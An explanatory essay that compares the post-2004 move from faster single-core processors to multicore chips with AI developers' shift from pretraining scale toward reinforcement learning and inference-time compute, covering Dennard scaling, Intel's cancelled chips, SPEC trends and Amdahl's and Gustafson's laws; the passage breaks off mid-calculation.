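# The shift from faster processors to multicore chips as a precedent for shifts in how AI improves

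## The two shifts and the claim that they are alike

For some thirty years, chipmakers improved computer processors by making each new one run faster than the last. Around 2004, the heat from ever faster chips made this impractical, and they began putting several processing units on one chip to work side by side. Twenty years later, AI companies made a change that many observers find similar. They had improved language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, mainly by training larger ones on more text. From late 2024, they relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and on having models work longer on each answer. People usually compare the two shifts to forecast that AI may keep advancing, as the chip industry did after 2004. Whether the history supports that forecast depends on the details of both shifts.

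### Cores, clocks and threads

A processor core is the part of a chip that reads and executes a program's instructions, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or skipping ahead if a result is zero. A clock signal keeps the core's circuits in step, and each tick is a clock cycle. A core with a clock speed of 3 gigahertz (GHz) goes through three billion cycles a second. How fast a program runs also depends on how much the core gets done per cycle, which varies between designs. One core may need three cycles to add two numbers and multiply the result by a third, while another needs two. Multiplying cycles per second by work per cycle roughly gives single-thread performance, the speed at which one core completes one sequence of dependent instructions.

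Such a sequence is called a thread. Programmers can write a program as a single thread or divide it into several that run on different cores at the same time. (Some cores can run two threads at once, but the threads share most of the core's machinery.) A program with one thread occupies one core, however many the chip has. Two cores at 3 GHz are therefore not equivalent to one core at 6 GHz, as *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) explained to programmers. A single-threaded program leaves the second core mostly idle, and even a program with many threads loses some time while the cores coordinate.

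Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up circuits) on a chip doubles about every two years. It is a separate claim from the one that each program runs faster every year, but for decades the two held together so reliably that people often used one name for both. Sutter distinguished them, noting that Moore's law applies principally to transistor density and that clock speed had grown at a similar exponential pace, from 500 MHz to 1 GHz to 2 GHz and, by the end of 2004, to a little over 3 GHz. Then clock speed flattened while the transistor count kept growing.

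Which programs benefit from extra transistors depends on how a designer uses them. The designer can enlarge the cache, the small, fast memory beside the core, or add circuitry that gets more done in each cycle. Most programs run faster with either change, without being modified. The designer can also add a second core, which helps a program only if it has a second thread to run.

### Three ways to spend computing power on a language model

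A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining is the first stage of setting them. The model receives text from an enormous collection and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 if the probability is one half and about 3.0 if it is one in twenty. The pretraining loss is the average penalty over text the model has not seen, and lower is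 better. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is the same measure on another scale. It would be 2 in the first case and 20 in the second, as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

This simple procedure drove most of the progress in language models for years. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of pretraining to 2018–2023 and attributes much of the progress from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in the amount of pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still regards pretraining as the foundation and describes the many other methods of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

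Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining, which makes a model good at continuing text but not yet at carrying out tasks. In RL the model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grades can come from people choosing between two answers, from another model, or from an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works. In *Scaling Laws*, a report from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) distinguish scorers that grade only the final result from scorers that grade each step of the working and can therefore locate the mistake. RL depends on pretraining, which in Raschka's account gives the model the knowledge that later training lets it access.

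Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. One way to use more of it is to have the model write out intermediate steps before answering. Another is to run the model many times on the same question and take the most common answer, or have a separate checker choose the best. The idea is older than today's language models. Patel and colleagues cite AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which searched through possible continuations before each move. By their figures, AlphaGo's Elo rating is about 5,200 with that search and 3,000 without it, while the best human players are rated around 3,800. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every question the model answers, but pays for inference-time compute with each question (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time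 in Large Reasoning Models*).

Suppose someone asks a model to add up a bill of 47, 8, 93, 21 and 66. A model that answers at once has to produce the total in its next tokens, without writing down partial sums, and it may well give a plausible but wrong number. A reasoning model, which developers have trained with RL to write out long working first, writes 55, 148, 169 and 235, and may add the list again from the other end to check before it answers. Its answer is more reliable but uses many times more tokens.

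Laber and colleagues gave tasks of this kind to five reasoning models from one family, with lists of up to 500 numbers. Longer lists required longer reasoning, and every model's success rate fell as the lists grew, at a speed that depended on the model's size. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could typically handle a list of about 26 numbers, and the largest, with 70 billion, about 360. Size therefore still mattered even though all five models wrote out their reasoning.

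### The case for optimism

By late 2024, newspapers and analysts were reporting that AI progress had stalled. Larger models seemed to improve less over their predecessors than earlier generations had, and good new text for training was running short. Patel and colleagues rebutted this in a report that December, and the history of processors was central to their argument.

Clock speed was a common measure of processors while Dennard scaling lasted, that is, while smaller transistors ran faster at the same power per unit of chip area. Anyone who kept using that measure afterwards would have concluded that processors had stopped improving, but computing power kept growing as the industry moved to multicore designs and other methods. Patel and colleagues compare the AI commentators of 2024 to the "computer enthusiasts in 2004" who made this mistake. In their view, these commentators saw pretraining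 slow down and mistook one trend for the whole field, overlooking RL and inference-time compute, whose promise OpenAI's o1 model had just shown.

The report also holds that developers can "stack" scaling laws. A scaling law, loosely, is a regular relation between the computing power put in and the performance that comes out. If there are several, developers can use all of them, and pretraining becomes one source of improvement among others. Total performance would then keep rising, as it did under Moore's law, even while one source slowed. NVIDIA's *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI* adopts this framing and counts three laws, for pretraining, for the training after it, and for "long thinking" at the time of use. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the chips for all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent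 experts, has less of a stake and agrees about the direction of the change. It finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

The SemiAnalysis argument contains two claims that need different support. The first is that a flat line on a single measure does not prove that a field has stopped progressing. One counterexample is enough to establish this, and processors after 2004 provide one. The second is a forecast that AI's total rate of progress will hold up. This depends on how much progress RL and inference-time compute actually produce, and the history of processors is not evidence of that. Patel and colleagues also cited spending as evidence. Amazon, for instance, was preparing 400,000 of its own chips for the AI company Anthropic, at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion.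 Spending on that scale is good evidence of what the buyers expected, but weaker evidence that they were right.

### The same history, less cheerfully

A programmer in 2004 had reason to see the change differently. Sutter expected processors to keep getting more powerful, but was concerned about who would benefit. Until then, performance gains had come mainly from higher clock speeds, more work per cycle, and larger caches, all of which sped up ordinary single-threaded programs. A company could leave a program unchanged for years, and it would still run faster on each new machine its customers bought. This was the "free lunch" in the title of Sutter's essay.

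Sutter expected the next few years' gains to come from cores that run two threads, multicore chips, and larger caches. Only the caches would do much for existing software. To get the other gains, programmers had to redesign their programs to use several cores at once, which is hard and, for some problems, impossible. *Software and the Concurrency Revolution*, a 2005 article in the magazine ACM Queue, similarly said that mainstream developers had been able to ignore parallel programming for thirty years, and predicted that the new machines would force major changes in how they worked.

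Both readings accept that chips kept improving and that existing programs stopped getting faster without being rewritten. SemiAnalysis looks at what the best chips could do in total, whereas the programmers of 2004 looked at how a given program ran when its owner bought a new computer. Someone who built a product on a language model in 2022 was in much the same position as that owner. When a larger pretrained model came out, the builder could swap it in and expect better results on nearly everything. If the newer gains arrive mainly on tasks that a machine can grade, or only for customers who will wait and pay for long answers, AI could advance quickly overall while many users notice little improvement.

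### Four questions inside the comparison

In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) extend the analogy between AI and computers much further than SemiAnalysis did. They match the language model to the processor, the text it can take in at once to main memory, and the software that runs AI agents to the operating system. They also caution that "an analogy, however, is not a theory", and that a purely rhetorical comparison yields no testable predictions. Breaking the comparison between the two shifts into four questions makes it easier to test, since some answers may favour the optimists and others may not.

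Manufacturers' published clock speeds settle whether the old route stalled for processors, but sources disagree about pretraining, partly because they measure different things. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* finds that the amount of computation used for pretraining increased very little after GPT-4. Raschka looks at the loss instead and maintains that pretraining never plateaued. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own figures, the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

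Adding a second core at the same clock speed less than doubles performance even in the ideal case, and the gain was far smaller for most of the programs people were running in 2004. The equivalent measure for AI would be how much performance improves with ten times more RL, or ten times more working time, compared with ten times more pretraining.

The benefit of multicore chips was limited because extra cores don't speed up steps that must wait for one another. Some jobs split easily. For example, two people can each add up half of a long bill and then combine their totals. Other jobs must be done in order because each step needs the result of the one before. Long reasoning by a language model is also a sequence of steps, so it is an open question how much of it a developer can divide among many copies of a model running at once.

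After 2004, the work of adapting to multicore chips fell largely on programmers, who had not caused the change and could not reverse it. In AI, the work of adapting might fall on the companies that train the models, which have to find tasks they can grade reliably. It might instead fall on the businesses that build products on those models, or on users, who may have to choose between a quick answer and a slow, expensive one.

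## Why single-core speed stopped rising

Clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips had become too hot to cool at a reasonable price. For decades, each new generation of smaller transistors had used less power per transistor, which let designers add transistors and raise the clock speed at the same time. By about 2004, shrinking transistors saved much less power than it once had.

### How smaller transistors kept power in check

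A processor's transistors form gates, small circuits that each carry out one logical step, such as outputting a 1 only if both inputs are 1. Whenever a gate's output changes, electric charge flows into or out of the wiring behind it. The power this takes is roughly

P = C V² f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the output holds per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of changes per second, which rises with the clock speed. The voltage is squared because a higher voltage moves more charge and also puts more energy into each unit of charge.

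In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor affects this power. Suppose every length falls to 0.7 of its old value, about one manufacturing generation. A gate then takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit on the chip. Its wires are shorter and hold less charge, and it switches faster, so the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. The total power depends on whether engineers can lower the voltage too.

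| After one shrink to 0.7 | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per gate (C) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared (V²) | 0.49 | 1 |
| Clock speed (f) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per gate (C V² f) | 0.49 | 1 |
| Gates per unit of area | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 |

The middle column shows Dennard scaling, in which each step gave chipmakers twice as many gates, each 43% faster, for the same area and power. With the voltage fixed, the same step doubles the heat from every square millimetre. A designer can avoid the extra heat by shrinking the old circuit to half the area and leaving the rest of the chip unused. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the resulting chip is about 1.4 times as fast as its predecessor, when the industry had come to expect a threefold gain.

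In practice, processors got hotter even while Dennard scaling lasted, because designers raised clock speeds by more than the faster transistors alone allowed. They did this partly by pipelining, which divides the handling of each instruction into short stages so that the clock cycle can be shorter. The National Research Council measures the effect by the number of standard gate delays that fit into one cycle, which fell from 60–90 at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–2004. Pipelining and better circuits had therefore made clocks roughly four times as fast as smaller transistors alone would have. The extra speed took extra power, and by the early 2000s the hottest processors were close to 130 watts, which the council gives as the physical limit for air cooling. When voltage stopped falling, designers could not let power rise much further.

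### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage applied to it passes its threshold voltage. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. To lower the supply voltage without slowing the transistor, engineers therefore have to lower the threshold too.

Lowering a transistor's threshold voltage makes it leak more current when it is supposed to be off. The threshold corresponds to an energy barrier that electrons must cross, and because electrons in a warm chip have a range of energies, a few always have enough to cross it. By the National Research Council's figures, this leakage current grows about tenfold each time the threshold falls by 100 millivolts.

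Transistor threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 700 millivolts multiplies the leakage current by ten, which is still negligible, but lowering it to 300 multiplies the original current by 100,000. The Pentium 4 of 2002 had 55 million transistors, all of which leak current and so use power even when they are idle.

The problem began to constrain designs at the 130-nanometre manufacturing generation, and at the next, 90 nanometres, leakage became a noticeable part of total chip power. Engineers then had to trade leakage power against switching power. A higher threshold voltage reduces leakage but slows the gates, and a higher supply voltage restores the speed but increases switching power. The council says the balance is best when leakage power is about 30% of switching power. Near that point, cutting both voltages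 further adds more leakage power than it saves in switching power, so supply voltage almost stopped falling.

Refrigerating the chip reduces leakage, but the equipment and electricity usually cost more than the gain is worth. Changing the material doesn't help much, because transistors made from nanotubes or graphene also control current with an energy barrier. Because the limit came from the physics of the device, spending more on the same approach could not remove it. A slowdown in AI pretraining caused by high costs or a shortage of text would be easier to reverse.

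### Slow memory and the search for independent instructions

Heat ruled out much faster clocks, but a core can also speed up by doing more in each cycle. Designers had pursued this for years, with diminishing returns.

One obstacle was slow memory. *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a 2006 report from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that fetching a value from main memory takes about 200 clock cycles, while a multiplication can take as few as four. A faster clock does not shorten the wait, so if a program spends half its time waiting for memory, doubling the clock speed makes it only a third faster. Caches help, but a program that works through more data than the cache can hold still has to wait.

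The other obstacle was a shortage of instructions that a core could run at the same time. Suppose a program adds a and b, adds c and d, and then multiplies the two sums. The additions don't depend on each other, so a core with two adders can do both in one cycle, but the multiplication has to wait for both sums. Engineers call this instruction-level parallelism, and the hardware finds it within a single thread without the programmer's help.

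Finding more instructions that a core can run at the same time takes a lot of circuitry. By Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb at Intel, doubling the number of transistors in a core made it only about 50% faster. Part of the difficulty is that programs constantly branch, meaning that the next instruction depends on a result the core has not yet computed. To stay busy, the core predicts which way each branch will go and starts on the instructions that follow. A core with 60 instructions in progress may have about 15 unresolved branches among them. For all 15 predictions to be right 90% of the time, each one has to be right 99.3% of the time. When a prediction is wrong, the core discards the work that followed it, wasting the energy used to do that work.

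The Berkeley report called the combined limits of power, memory and instruction-level parallelism a "Brick Wall". Power was the most immediate limit, but the other two prevented designers from getting their usual gains through better core designs at the same clock speed.

### Intel gives up on the faster Pentium 4

Intel, the largest chipmaker, had designed its main product, the Pentium 4, around high clock speeds. The chip, which first shipped in November 2000, had an unusually deep pipeline. *The Microarchitecture of the Intel® Pentium® 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (2004) describes how the chip's designers moved instruction decoding out of the main loop by storing decoded instructions in a special cache. The Pentium 4 did less work per cycle than some competitors but ran more cycles per second.

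Clock speeds kept rising for a while. By Sutter's account, Intel reached 2 GHz in August 2001. In April 2002, it announced a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 and a target of 3 GHz by the end of that year. In February 2004, it announced a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 made with the new 90-nanometre process, the generation in which current leakage had become serious.

KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* cites a January 2004 report by the hardware site AnandTech on early samples of Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4. The samples drew about 150 watts at 2.8 GHz, roughly 50% more than the 90-nanometre Pentium 4 at the same speed. A finished chip might have drawn less, but the samples already exceeded the limit for air cooling at a modest clock speed.

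Intel cancelled Tejas in May 2004, together with Jayhawk, a related chip for servers. Its spokesman Bill Kircos told eWeek that engineers could deliver dual-core chips sooner than planned, which made both projects unnecessary. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* instead linked the decision to the power consumption of fast 90-nanometre chips, and reported that Intel was bringing its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months. A New York Times report by John Markoff, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), said Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Kircos's explanation is compatible with the others, since Intel would have had less reason to hurry its dual-core plans if a cool, fast successor had been almost ready.

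The 4 GHz chip that Intel cancelled in 2004 was a faster version of the existing Pentium 4, though people sometimes mistake it for Tejas. Intel postponed the chip in July 2004 to early 2005, then dropped it in October (Hachman, *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4*, 2004). The fastest Pentium 4 would run at 3.8 GHz. Intel's clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold in the 25 years since the 5 MHz 8088 of 1979 (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*). In the Financial Times, Simon London described the decision as the end of a 30-year strategy (*Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*, 2004).

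Intel said in Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores* that it could have built a 4 GHz chip, but that performance and power no longer scaled well together. Sources also told the site of manufacturing problems. Sutter mentions that Intel had even faster samples running in its laboratories, with cooling equipment that was impractical for an office. The power wall was therefore a practical limit. Each additional gigahertz was still possible, but it required more electricity and cooling than customers would accept.

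The Pentium 4's design caused some of Intel's trouble. Tom's Hardware observed that Intel's rival AMD was still raising the speed of its Athlon 64 without apparent difficulty, and that a 2.6 GHz Athlon beat Intel's fastest processors in many tests. AMD's less extreme design had more room for speed increases. But clock speeds flattened across the industry, and AMD also turned to dual-core chips in 2005, so the Pentium 4's design can explain why Intel reached the limit so abruptly but not why the limit existed.

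### How far single-thread performance slowed

Clock speed alone exaggerates the change. The time a core takes to run real programs is a better measure. The standard tests come from an industry body called SPEC, whose integer tests cover programs that work mainly with whole numbers, such as compilers. *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025), the leading textbook on processor design, uses these tests to track performance from 1978 into the early 2020s. Its opening chapter divides recent decades into four periods.

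| Period | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | about 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |

At these rates, performance rose about fifteenfold from 2003 to 2022. If it had kept growing by 52% a year, it would have risen almost 3,000-fold.

*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) found nearly the same break using 5,052 SPEC results from 715 processor models. Mainstream performance rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, which is also 52% a year, and then 4.6-fold over the next eight years, or 21% a year. The author drew the trend line by eye, but the drop is far too large for the choice of line to explain. Both studies rely on SPEC data, so they are not fully independent.

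The rate for the most recent period is less certain. The textbook's previous edition put the final stage at only 3–4% a year, a figure that still appears in lecture slides such as Simon Fraser University's *04 Technology*. The new edition, with several more years of data, raises it to 9%. However, since 2007 the fastest results have come from machines with automatic parallelisation switched on. On these machines, the compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) spreads parts of the work over several cores. Hennessy and colleagues warn that this makes single-core speed harder to judge. The 9% probably includes some gains from extra cores, so true single-thread growth may be lower.

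The causes of the slowdown also changed over time. The book attributes the break in 2003 to power and to the limits of instruction-level parallelism. It attributes the next one partly to Amdahl's law, the rule that the serial part of a job limits what extra processors can add. It connects the slowdown after 2015 with the slowing of Moore's law. If transistor counts had kept doubling every two years from the 1.17 billion of Intel's newest processor in the book's 2010 edition, a processor in 2022 would have had about 106 billion. Apple's M2, released that year, had 20 billion.

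Single-thread performance never stopped rising, though. The fastest chips in the textbook's series ran at about 3 GHz in 2003 and could briefly reach about 5 GHz by the early 2020s. Chips can reach such speeds briefly because their cores share one heat limit, so one core can run faster while the others are idle. Higher clock speeds account for a factor of about 1.6 in the fifteenfold gain. The rest, a factor of about nine, came mostly from getting more done per cycle and partly from automatic parallelisation. *Advanced Architecture*, a 2026 University of San Francisco lecture, lists the main techniques in a modern core, including better branch prediction, several levels of cache, and out-of-order execution, in which a core that is waiting for data works on later instructions that don't need it. None of these techniques was new in 2004, but designers still had many transistors to use in improving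 them.

The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) analyzed 9,161 SPEC integer results from 2017 to 2024, a period when scores were still rising. It modeled each score from the machine's clock speed, processor family, and memory bandwidth (how much data it can move to and from memory per second). Going from the slowest clock in the sample, 1.7 GHz, to the fastest, 4.7 GHz, raised the predicted score by only about 22%, while going from the lowest bandwidth to the highest doubled it.

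This probably overstates the importance of memory. Newer memory usually comes with newer processors, and the formula distinguishes processors only by broad families, such as Intel's Xeon Gold, that span several generations. Some of the apparent effect of bandwidth may come from better cores. The author also suspects larger caches produced most of the gains but had not yet tested this. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that single-core progress ended when clock speeds levelled off.

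### Why two slower cores won

After 2004, each generation of chips gave chipmakers more transistors but almost no additional power to run them. The formula for power explains why they used the extra transistors for a second core.

Within a certain range, the highest clock speed a core can sustain is roughly proportional to its voltage. If a designer lowers both by 20%, power falls to about 51% of its former level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), while speed falls only to 80%. Two such cores together use about as much power as the original. If they divide a job perfectly, they complete 1.6 times as much work in the same time.

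The fair comparison is with a single core of twice the size, which uses the same number of transistors. By Pollack's rule, that core is about 1.5 times as fast at the original clock speed but uses about twice the power. Lowering its voltage and clock by 20% brings the power back to the original level and leaves it 1.2 times as fast as the old core. The larger core would therefore speed up every program by 20%, while two cores would speed up programs that could use both by 60% and slow down the rest by 20%. These idealised numbers leave out leakage and the overhead of coordinating two cores, but they show that the switch made ordinary programs slower than they could have been, in exchange for a higher combined speed across both cores.

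Intel's past designs suggested that chips could do much more total work by using many simpler cores. The National Research Council cites an analysis that compared Intel designs from the 1989 i486 to the Pentium 4, factoring out improvements in manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as an i486 built with the same technology would have been, but it used 23 times the power. In principle, 23 of the simpler cores could have run on that power and done nearly four times as much in total, provided there was enough independent work for all of them.

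This way of saving power has a limit too. Each reduction in voltage brings it closer to the threshold, where gates become very slow, and a designer can remove only so much circuitry from a core. The council estimated that simpler cores could reduce the energy per instruction by a factor of about 10 at most, compared with the most powerful single-core chips. After that, adding cores would again produce more heat. In 2011 the council predicted that power would limit even multicore systems within a decade. Multicore chips used the available power better, but they did not bring back the falling voltages that earlier progress had depended on.

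In 1996, Kunle Olukotun and colleagues at Stanford University argued for putting several processors on one chip, but single cores were still improving by more than 50% a year and the proposal attracted little attention. IBM shipped a dual-core server processor, the POWER4, in 2001. Dual-core chips reached ordinary desktop computers in 2005 with Intel's Pentium D and AMD's Athlon 64 X2, and Sun Microsystems released an eight-core server chip, Niagara, the same year.

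AMD had integrated its two cores more closely than Intel, whose first design, according to Sutter, "basically just glues together two Xeons". Intel was in a hurry to switch to dual-core chips. When it gave up on 4 GHz in late 2004, it had no dual-core desktop chip on sale, but according to Tom's Hardware, it expected such chips to make up 40% of its high-performance desktop segment and 70% of the equivalent notebook segment by the end of 2006.

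## What extra cores can and cannot speed up

Almost every program has steps that must run in order, and these serial steps take as long on 64 cores as on one. Amdahl's law, named after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the largest speedup extra cores can produce when part of the work is serial.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core. It spends 5 of those seconds on serial work, such as reading its input and combining results, and 95 on work that splits evenly among any number of cores. On eight cores, the divisible work takes 95/8 = 11.9 seconds and the serial work still takes 5, so the program finishes in 16.9 seconds and runs 5.9 times as fast. On 64 cores it takes 6.5 seconds, a speedup of 15.4. Even with unlimited cores it would need 5 seconds, so the speedup cannot exceed 20.

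For the general case, set the running time on one core to 1. Let p be the share of that time that can be split and n the number of cores. The serial part takes 1 − p and the rest takes p/n. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

As n grows, p/n shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Share that can be split (p) | 2 cores | 8 cores | 64 cores | Upper limit |
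|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 7.5 | 39.3 | 100 |

A small fraction of serial work hardly affects a program's speedup on two cores but limits it heavily on 64. On 64 cores, a program with 1% serial work speeds up about two and a half times as much as one with 5%.

The formula also shows which programs lost out when chipmakers switched to dual-core designs. In the idealised comparison of chips with equal power, each of the two cores ran at 80% of the old speed, so the dual-core chip beats the old single core only on programs with p above 40%. To beat the larger single core that the same transistors could have made, p has to be at least about 60%.

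*Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967), the short conference paper that made the formula famous, contains no equations. In it, Amdahl defended single processors against proposals to connect many of them. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production work were for what he called data management housekeeping, and that share had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve it, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. With a serial share between a fifth and a seventh, parallel processing could speed up the work by five to seven times at most.

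Amdahl also compared adding a second processor with putting more hardware into a single computer. Two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switches between them, and would deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes need the same memory at the same moment. From historical prices, he estimated that doubling the hardware in a single computer should give four times the performance. This comparison no longer held by 2004. Under Pollack's rule, a core's speed grows with the square root of its transistor count, so doubling the transistors made it only about 1.4 times as fast. Two cores had become the better use of those transistors for any program that could keep both busy, although serial work still limited the speedup from extra cores.

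### Larger jobs on larger machines

In 1988, three researchers at Sandia National Laboratories won a prize for speedups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), major newspapers ran stories within days suggesting that someone had disproved Amdahl's law. Gustafson, one of the three, gave a more careful explanation in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988).

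The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves, and an unstable fluid, with serial shares of 0.4–0.8%. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but the reported speedups were 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson argued that the formula assumes a job of fixed size, whereas people who get a larger computer usually give it a larger job. A physicist might use a finer grid and still expect the result in the same time. Loading the program and other serial steps take about as long as before, so nearly all the added work can be split among the processors.

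Gustafson therefore started from the running time on the parallel machine. Set that time to 1, and let s be the share of it that the machine spends on serial work. For the remaining 1 − s, all n processors are busy. A single processor would need s for the serial part and n(1 − s) for the rest, so the speedup is

S = s + n(1 − s) = n − s(n − 1)

Gustafson credited this formula, usually called Gustafson's law, to E. Barsis, a Sandia colleague. With s = 0.05 and 64 cores, it gives a speedup of 64 − 0.05 × 63, or about 61. Amdahl's law gives 15.4 for what looks like the same 5%.

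*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the two percentages measure different things. Amdahl's is the serial share of the running time on one processor, while Gustafson's is the serial share on the parallel machine, where the divisible work takes less time. If a 64-core run takes 100 seconds, 5 of them serial, one core would need 5 seconds for the serial part and 95 × 64 = 6,080 seconds for the rest. The serial share on one core is then 5 out of 6,085 seconds, or 0.08%, and Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 61. The two laws are mathematically equivalent, and the disagreement is about which jobs people want to run.

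Amdahl's calculation suits someone who wants the same result sooner, such as a programmer waiting for a compiler. Gustafson's suits someone who wants a bigger result in the same time. A weather forecast, for example, has to be ready by a fixed hour, and a larger computer allows a finer grid. Extra processors can handle the extra grid points, but they don't help with every kind of growth. Gustafson also lists the number of time steps among the things users increase, and each step in a simulation starts from the result of the one before. Adding time steps therefore makes the sequence longer, as longer reasoning does for a language model.

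Amdahl's version usually applied to ordinary desktop computers in 2005, because the size of people's tasks, such as editing a document, rarely grew with the number of cores.

### When another core slows the work down

Neither formula includes the time cores spend coordinating, so under both, adding a core never slows a program down. Real cores take time to exchange results, and they must avoid changing the same data at once. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which lets only one core at a time run a piece of code while others wait.

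Keeping the cores' caches consistent also takes time. Each core keeps copies of the data it uses in its own cache, so several cores may hold copies of the same value. When one core changes the value, the hardware has to invalidate the other copies, and the other cores have to fetch the new value before they can continue. Programmers don't have to write any instructions for this and may not notice it.

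Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds such costs to Amdahl's law:

S = n / (1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1))

Here σ is the serial fraction, and κ is the overhead of keeping data consistent between pairs of processors. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's. Otherwise the last term eventually outweighs the others, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of processors.

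With a serial fraction of 5% and a κ of 0.001, each pair of cores adds very little overhead, and eight cores give a speedup of 5.7, close to the 5.9 they would give without it. The speedup peaks at about 9.0 on 31 cores, then falls to 7.8 on 64 and 5.4 on 128, which is slower than on eight. Gunther compares the effect to the rule in software management that adding people to a late project makes it later. Searching text in parallel avoids the problem because it requires almost no coordination, but an online reservation system, in which many users change the same records, is slowed by both serial work and coordination between cores.

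A collapse can be much steeper than in this example. In *Non-scalable locks are dangerous*, Boyd-Wickizer, Kaashoek and colleagues tested Linux on a 48-core machine. In one test, each core repeatedly obtained a small block of memory from the operating system and gave it back. Nine cores together completed 4.7 times as many of these operations as one core, but all 48 completed only 35% as many as one core.

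On a single core, the code behind the lock took up 7% of each operation, so Amdahl's law predicts a speedup of about 11 on 48 cores. The rest of the loss came from the way Linux passed the lock from one core to the next. Its locks worked like numbered tickets at a shop counter. Each waiting core took a number and kept checking its cached copy of a shared "now serving" value. Whenever that value changed, every waiting core had to fetch it again, and the hardware handled the fetches one at a time, at roughly a hundred clock cycles each. Each handover therefore took longer when more cores were waiting, which gave other cores more time to join the queue.

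Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues prevented the collapse by replacing the locks with a type in which each core checks its own value, so that a handover disturbs only the next core in line. The change to Linux took about 1,000 lines. With many cores running, performance improved at least 3.5-fold in the four tests, and more than 16-fold in one of them. But the new locks couldn't remove the need to share data, and performance still peaked at two cores in a test where all the cores opened and closed a single file.

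The tests included a real mail server, which ran well up to 39 cores and then collapsed, although the code protected by the lock accounted for only 0.8% of its work. Earlier, in *An Analysis of Linux Scalability to Many Cores*, Boyd-Wickizer, Clements and colleagues had found that six of seven applications ran into bottlenecks inside Linux on 48 cores. They removed or avoided these bottlenecks with mostly standard techniques and 3,002 lines of changes to the operating system. Some of the early disappointment with multicore chips therefore came from software that nobody had previously had reason to test on so many cores.

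### One large core and many small ones

Amdahl's law takes the speed of each core as given, but a chip designer can choose it. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2008) considers how best to divide a fixed number of transistors among cores. It measures the chip in units, each enough for one simple core with a speed of 1. A designer can combine r units into a larger core, which by Pollack's rule has a speed of √r, so four units make a core twice as fast and 16 units make a core four times as fast.

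Consider a chip with 64 units. The designer could build 64 small cores, a single huge one, or something in between. Another option is to combine 16 units into one large core with a speed of 4 and use the other 48 units for small cores. Serial work then runs on the large core, and divisible work runs on all of them, at a combined speed of 4 + 48 = 52. If 95% of the work can be split, the speedup over one small core is

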